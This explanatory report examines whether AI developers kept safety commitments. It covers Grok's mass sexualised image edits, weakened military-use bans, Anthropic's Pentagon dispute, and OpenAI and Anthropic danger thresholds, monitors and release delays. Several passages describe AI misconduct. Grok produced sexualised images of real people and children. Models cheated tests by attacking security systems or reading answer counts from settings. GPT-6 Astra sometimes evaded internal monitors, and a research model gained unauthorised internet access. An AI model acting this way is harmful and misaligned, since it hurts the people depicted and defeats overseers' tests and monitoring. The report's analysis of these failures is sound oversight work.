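xAI's acceptable use policy prohibits pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photos of women so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok did so on a huge scale and posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

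The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, but they could still make sexualised ones. About five days later it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

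Grok posted the images in public, so outsiders could sample them and estimate how many there were, which they can't do with private chats. The three million figure isn't a count of violations, since a picture of an adult in a bikini is sexualised but not necessarily pornographic. The images of children are much less open to dispute, and there xAI broke its own rule, or at least let its product break it thousands of times.

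xAI could say that the users broke the rules and that it acted against the abuse. But Grok created and published the images itself, and xAI controlled what Grok would agree to make. Nobody had to find hidden accounts or trace a criminal network. X was able to announce a technical block within about two weeks, so a similar block was probably feasible before launch.

### Rules that changed

Several developers once ruled out military work, and most of them have since changed their minds.

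| Developer | Earlier rule | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed in January 2024 | Bans on developing weapons and harming people |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | Exception for US agencies and their contractors in November 2024 | The ban for other users |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed in February 2025 | A general promise to respect international law and human rights |
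| Anthropic | Its ordinary usage policy | Looser terms for national security work, in force by January 2026 | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

OpenAI made its change quietly, and the public learned of it from The Intercept. The company said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording could have ruled out useful national security work such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive work instead of deleting the whole category.

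Google made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the pledge seven years later, it cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Meta announced its exception allowing the US military to use Llama three days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used the model without permission to build ChatBIT.

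All of these changes count as "withdrawn or weakened", since none of them shows that a company broke a rule while it was in force. They show that a company can drop a ban on military work once the work becomes attractive. Neither OpenAI nor Google had to announce beforehand that it was considering a change. Sceptics had reason to expect that Anthropic might drop its remaining limits in the same way.

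### When the customer is a government

In 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, the company cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used, but kept its other business with the Israeli military. Microsoft enforced its rule against a valuable customer, but only after journalists found the problem.

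Anthropic's dispute was larger and involved its own government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work were already permissive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and even offensive cyber operations.

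In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop two. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. It also ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, because it considered Claude too unreliable for a task where mistakes could kill people.

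On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

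The government retaliated the next day. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

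### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Anthropic can't change a model or switch it off after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials were expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

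The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing its job. The majority held that good intentions made no difference. It reasoned that even if Anthropic had no remote switch, it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the military couldn't keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such changes (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

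Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deception and subversion, and thought the law was never meant for a contractor that openly states its restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat. If the majority's reading stands, the government can treat any developer's limit on military use as a security risk in itself.

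On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had transferred 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by early September, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools altogether. OpenAI and Google have taken over the work, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

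### How much did Anthropic's refusal cost, and what did it protect?

Anthropic knew the likely consequences when it refused, because Hegseth had spelled out the threat two days earlier. It told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic made these forecasts as a litigant, and Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage, but the company has still lost the Pentagon as a customer. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

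The two courts disagree about what caused the loss. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal and that the public criticism brought on the punishment. If so, part of the loss came from speaking out, not from keeping the limits. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. In April it had already called that refusal the impetus for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Although the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its explanation makes the refusal look more like a promise kept despite the loss.

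Anthropic may also have benefited. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, and a reputation for standing firm is valuable to a company that markets itself on safety. But Anthropic is unlikely to have expected good publicity to be worth more than the business it was risking. This commitment should count as "kept", and at a real cost to the company.

But the label covers only Anthropic's refusal to remove the limits, not what the military did with Claude. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring software in the government version of Claude recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read. If an analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic probably wouldn't have found out. So whether the Pentagon obeyed the limits while they were in force is "unknown".

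Critics of military AI can also object that the limits left a lot out. Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, but not of anyone else. Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence in Maven, the programme that Google's employees had protested against. The media reported that Claude also played a role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had raised concerns about this with Palantir, the contractor involved. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of its tools. The operation didn't fall under either limit, so Anthropic didn't break its commitment, but people who heard that the company had "red lines" on military use may have imagined something stricter.

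The limits may not have been absolute either. Michael testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call the company to request an exception to one of them. Having to call the company during an operation would be awkward for a military commander, which helps explain why officials accused Anthropic of wanting a veto.

The Pentagon's supporters think a supplier shouldn't have this power. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the federal court in California gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the two limits would have changed little for the military in practice. But the department objected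 to a company setting them, while Anthropic doubted that the law alone would prevent the uses it feared.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they can't see how the military uses OpenAI's models either.

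## What happened when models reached danger thresholds?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced four times that a model had reached a new danger threshold or that they couldn't rule it out. They switched on extra safeguards each time, although critics say OpenAI once left out a safeguard its own rules required. Promises to stop developing dangerous models have fared worse. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have rules they can loosen if a competitor is less careful.

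### How an if-then promise works

An if-then promise commits a developer to having a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular ability. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy this way in September 2023, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Such promises are easy to make because developers have to do little to keep them until a model becomes dangerous, and by then the company has spent a great deal on the model and wants to sell it.

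OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and to have them during development as well for a Critical model.

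The company decides whether its model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper tests or recommend safeguards, but top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Under the policy Anthropic had in force in 2025, its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Outsiders may test the model or advise the company, but they have no vote.

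Passing the tests doesn't automatically put a model over a threshold, because OpenAI's advisory group weighs all the available evidence. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have usually acted when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, as the table shows.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's judgment | Main safeguards added | Disputed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Could not rule it out | Filters for weapons-related content; tighter security for weights | Anthropic had narrowed the security promise eight days earlier |
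| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High, biology | Treated as High, as a precaution | Two-stage monitoring of conversations | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Monitoring for hacking; identity checks for some users | No adequate safeguards against the model itself misbehaving inside OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Reached | Stronger refusals; monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions; isolated research systems | Whether OpenAI should have halted all development |

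### The biology thresholds

Anthropic's ASL-3 rules for released models are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop them. It says it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but gives no figures.

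It is still unclear whether the models needed these safeguards. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

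That makes ASL-3 a fairly good example of a kept promise, but only for the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic took on the burden of those safeguards without proof that it had to, and has kept improving them since. Whether it kept the security half of the promise is "unknown" because of the dispute over the narrower wording on employees.

In June 2025, OpenAI said its models were approaching its High threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing, as it recounts in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as its first High system in biology. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decided whether to block the answer.

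OpenAI has kept up the precaution, treating its later flagship models as High in biology too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a recent outside test by SecureBio, the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. About one dangerous request in six still got some kind of answer, though such answers vary in how much they would help an attacker. Astra also answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so the stronger protection turns away more legitimate questions from biologists.

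OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but set no minimum refusal rate. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI turned on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which is enough to call that promise kept. They can't check whether the safeguards were sufficient without knowing what OpenAI would have considered insufficient.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the pass mark on all three of the company's tests for High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines a model as High if it can run a whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target, or can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The tests used professional hacking puzzles, a set of flawed web applications and a simulated computer network.

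The model improved only slightly on its predecessor in at least two of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a score of 90% on the web applications, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and no real change on the puzzles. OpenAI considered good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. It could have argued that the model fell short, which would have been easier, but it applied the High label because it couldn't rule the ability out.

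It then added several layers of protection against hackers:

- It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware to steal passwords.
- Automated monitors read prompts and answers, and blocked dangerous ones.
- OpenAI tracked risky behaviour by account and could suspend or ban users.
- People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reports.

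Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the second-stage monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six of the sample requests OpenAI had given them. UK AISI developed another in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI decided these findings should not block the release, because finding a jailbreak took a lot of effort and a user who succeeded could still lose their account.

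The monitors also inconvenienced legitimate users. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second-stage monitor caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. The false alarm rate would be different in ordinary use. But OpenAI chose to catch more attackers even though this meant flagging more security professionals whose work looks like an attack, which has a commercial cost.

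### Which safeguards did OpenAI's framework require?

The protections above all guard against people misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also covers a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to another computer. For High cybersecurity, the framework requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff. It sets no further condition on this requirement.

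The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not meeting this requirement, which OpenAI said it had meant only for models with long-range autonomy. Nolan quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't know this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Gallagher adds that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the requirement's wording unambiguous.

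The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in a column that describes the danger. A model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to break out of its developer's systems, so it makes sense to worry most about models that can do both. Another table lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research and requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. If that requirement is read as part of its row, it plausibly concerns models that have both abilities.

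But the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. The framework also lets OpenAI argue that a misaligned model would be safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report, not skip the report because of it. The critics' reading fits the text better, even if OpenAI is telling the truth about what it meant.

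Under the critics' reading, OpenAI itself supplied most of the evidence of a breach. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity afterwards and could not stop it. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. The open question is what OpenAI had promised to do. In a compliance rate, the case counts as "kept" under OpenAI's reading. Under the critics' reading, it counts as "partly kept" because the protections against misuse were in place.

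The argument became more serious after the Hugging Face hack in July, when some experts raised it again, according to Fortune (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs, and had not covered every training run or use of a model with access to tools. It later said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the hack.

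So OpenAI had stronger protection for customers than for some of its own experiments. The incident shows that the risk the disputed safeguard was meant to address was real. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise in February, because it involved other models and happened in a test, which may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released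 the model two days later.

OpenAI had tested Astra on real software in a laboratory. Experts gave it a goal and supervised it for safety, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official version, which Astra produced in another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

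The evidence from outside OpenAI was less clear. The testing company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these limits to argue for a lower rating, but it applied the Critical one.

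The framework has much less detail about Critical models than about High ones, as the comparison below shows.

| What OpenAI had written | What it did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that did not meet new security controls and continued the rest |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Isolated test systems, encrypted the weights, monitored all Astra work involving tools, and tested alignment before staff could use a new version |
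| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Strengthened refusals, restricted advanced hacking functions and extended misalignment monitoring to customers |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Was still rewriting it on 18 August |

The last row describes an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, but it mattered because OpenAI had never published a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still revising its safety rules eleven days after it stopped ruling out a Critical rating. OpenAI therefore had to decide what would count as sufficient with a nearly finished model waiting for release.

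Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a full Critical standard, but on 18 August OpenAI said that some Astra training and tests were running under the new controls, while a significant number of other projects remained paused. On a looser reading, OpenAI specified the necessary controls on 7 August and could continue any work that met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which is closer to the looser reading.

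The looser reading probably serves the rule's purpose, since the danger comes from insecure work and a blanket halt would also stop safety research. But it lets a company announce a Critical model and its own standard for handling the model on the same day. It seems fair to rate the commitment to halt as "partly kept" and the commitment to add safeguards before release as "kept".

Astra had substantial safeguards at release. According to OpenAI, it refused 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model facing a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four private groups of testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated searches found some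 jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks. OpenAI said it had added protections against these.

The monitoring also had gaps. The misalignment monitor runs alongside the model, so Astra could do harm before the monitor stopped it. One of OpenAI's developer interfaces lacks this monitoring, and for some requests through another, the system can send an alert but can't pause the model. More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over the reasoning it writes down, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says it takes this trend seriously and is still investigating.

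OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses itself, which counts in its favour. It still concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders can't properly check that judgment because OpenAI published only a summary of its safeguards report. Some of the secrecy is justified, since the full report would help attackers. Forlini covers a separate complaint about Astra's missing risk tiers.

The safeguards also required substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false.

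### Alerts and crossings that nobody announces

Google DeepMind sets early warning alerts below its danger thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. A model that sets off an alert hasn't reached the threshold, but one of its successors might soon. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for cyberattacks, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Later that year it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

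An early warning is useful because safeguards take months to build. It also lets Google acknowledge a growing risk without triggering the full set of safeguards. These alerts should not count as threshold crossings. The relevant promise is to prepare a response. Google announced one, but outsiders can see little of what it did next.

Developers' decisions that a model has not reached a threshold are even harder to check. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI says Astra falls short of this. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days. OpenAI wrote that this score was below its pass mark but did not disclose the mark.

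OpenAI had little to gain from understating Astra's capacity for self-improvement, since a High rating requires only security controls that the company already needed for other reasons. The incentive to understate will be much stronger at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt.

OpenAI does publish its pass marks for Critical biology. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting which modified viral shells would work, below the preliminary threshold of 0.600. OpenAI also retired two older tests and introduced three new ones, with thresholds based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Its reasons were sensible. For example, in one of the old tests, some versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test environment. But outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold that changes between models.

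A weakness of fixed numerical limits is that a developer can train and test a model until it barely passes. After xAI released a coding model that lied far more often than its framework allowed, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher reports scored 49%, just under the 50% limit. The newer model may simply have been more honest, or it may have been trained and tested until it passed.

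Even if developers kept their if-then promises at every announced crossing, a count of kept promises could therefore miss the most serious failures. The four crossings in the table are known only because Anthropic and OpenAI announced them, usually together with the safeguards. If a developer wrongly decided that its model was below a threshold, its promise would appear never to have applied.

### The promise to pause

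Several frameworks specify what happens if safeguards aren't ready when a model needs them. Anthropic's original policy was the clearest on this and called for a pause. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, is organized differently, separating the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap with security and alignment goals. It describes these as public goals on which it will grade its own progress, rather than "hard commitments". The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review it. The version in force since July 2026 keeps the same division between promises and recommendations. Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with promises to explain its plans and risks, which are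 much easier to keep and easier to check.

Other developers' promises depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI did not cite this clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

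In February 2025, Google said its adoption of safeguards might depend on what other companies did. This condition is looser and has no comparable list of requirements. Meta built the comparison with other companies into the threshold itself. Its framework from the same month called for stopping development of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so Meta would have no duty to stop if a rival's model already offered the same help.

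One reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company may achieve little by withholding a dangerous ability that is already freely available, and could lose influence to a careless one. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits how far standards could fall, while the other two clauses, as described here, have no such limit.

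### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Karnofsky defends the change partly by saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He thinks people should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change a lot, and says he would never have agreed to a rule that allowed changes only in the details. He also points out that he had written about escape clauses for if-then promises, and had hoped such promises would lead to regulation that bound everyone. Anthropic's March 2025 policy contained an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and Anthropic therefore added little to the overall risk.

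His other argument is that hard commitments distorted the company's priorities. They gave staff a reason to find that a model wasn't dangerous, and they could lead the company to work on meeting the letter of an old rule when other work would reduce risk more. Anthropic adds that it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Some of those levels might have required security that no company can achieve without government help.

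Critics reply that people understood the right to revise as permission to improve the safeguards, not to remove the pause, which was the main reason many of them supported the policy. One critic recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company's hands. Others say that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that these complaints probably have some truth, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

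The critics can also point to Anthropic's explanation. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That is more a reason to regret the promise than a discovery about how to reduce risk, and competitors were already racing when Anthropic made it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this outcome in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

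Karnofsky's argument about incentives is stronger than his argument about the right to revise. A promise that a company may cancel whenever it becomes burdensome gives outsiders very little to rely on, whatever the document says about updates. Removing the pause does make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then has fewer consequences. An outside body with the authority to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold would address the same incentive problem while keeping the pause, though Anthropic couldn't have created one with real authority by itself.

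OpenAI's handling of Astra is partial evidence against the claim that hard commitments make honest ratings impossible. OpenAI rated the model Critical even though its framework called for a halt at that level. However, it could write its own Critical standard and resume work quickly, so the rating delayed it by weeks. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been as candid if it had expected a delay of a year.

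Anthropic's pledge to pause counts as "withdrawn or weakened" if Karnofsky is right, but some critics would score it as "broken". They differ partly because they are counting different promises. In the written policy, Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions, and it says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels where it expected to be unable to comply. Employees may have promised in private that the company would not make such a change, but private assurances aren't public statements by the developer and leave little record to score. Critics can therefore be right that Anthropic misled them even though the written pledge belongs under "withdrawn or weakened".

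That label would change if evidence emerged that an Anthropic model had crossed a higher threshold before 24 February without the required safeguards. Anthropic has acknowledged that some models had clearly approached its thresholds and that it was substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It says it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

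## When have developers delayed or withheld a model on safety grounds?

Developers have delayed or withheld models on safety grounds at least eight times since 2019. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra in August 2026 is the clearest case of a delay that an earlier promise required. In most of the other cases, the developer chose to wait without having promised to, so the delay doesn't count as a kept commitment, though it may do more for safety than many kept promises.

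### When a delay counts as a costly promise kept

A delay is good evidence that a developer keeps its promises only if the developer had published a promise that required it. The developer must also have lost something by waiting, such as sales or a lead over competitors, and no other explanation should fit just as well. A company might hold back a model because the model is unfinished, because the company lacks the chips to serve everyone, or because calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good publicity.

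Published documents usually show whether a developer had promised to delay or withhold a model. Government advice doesn't count as a promise, so this excludes the 2023 suggestion in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that developers be prepared to pause if safeguards weren't in place. The length of a delay is harder to establish, because companies rarely say when they had planned to launch.

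### Three early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a much smaller version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's 2018 charter had forecast, but not promised, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it wasn't selling language models yet.

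In March 2024, OpenAI publicly showed Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but let only a small group of partners use it, citing the risk of impersonation. OpenAI had made no promise that required this restriction. Other companies were already selling voice copying, so OpenAI probably lost some business, and anyone who wanted to fake a voice could still do it.

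The third case is OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025, which anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed the release in June, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, because a company can't recall weights once it has published them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

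OpenAI's framework already required it to check for dangerous abilities before a release, so that promise may have played some part in the second delay, in July. There is also evidence that OpenAI did real safety work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the "High" threshold. But the June delay had nothing to do with safety, and OpenAI may also have wanted time in July to improve its model, because Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a strong open-weight model in the same week as the second delay. Whatever the reason, that delay lasted only 25 days.

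### What stopped in 2026

The delays of 2026 were larger, and three of them stopped or postponed training. The table includes only what the developers announced or confirmed.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Use by selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | 9 June, with another model of the same class |
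| OpenAI, July and August | Some uses of frontier models in research; two weeks of training on the latest models; part of the work on Astra | Smaller training runs, and work that met new security controls | The Hugging Face hack and Astra's hacking ability | In stages; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using runs of the newest models | ChatGPT and the public API | A research model gained limited internet access | 1 October |
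| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | No date given; GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November |
| Anthropic's next model, November | The start of pretraining | Smaller-scale research | A new internal standard, with no incident | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November | General release | Sale of existing models | Misuse filters below standard | No date |

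### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

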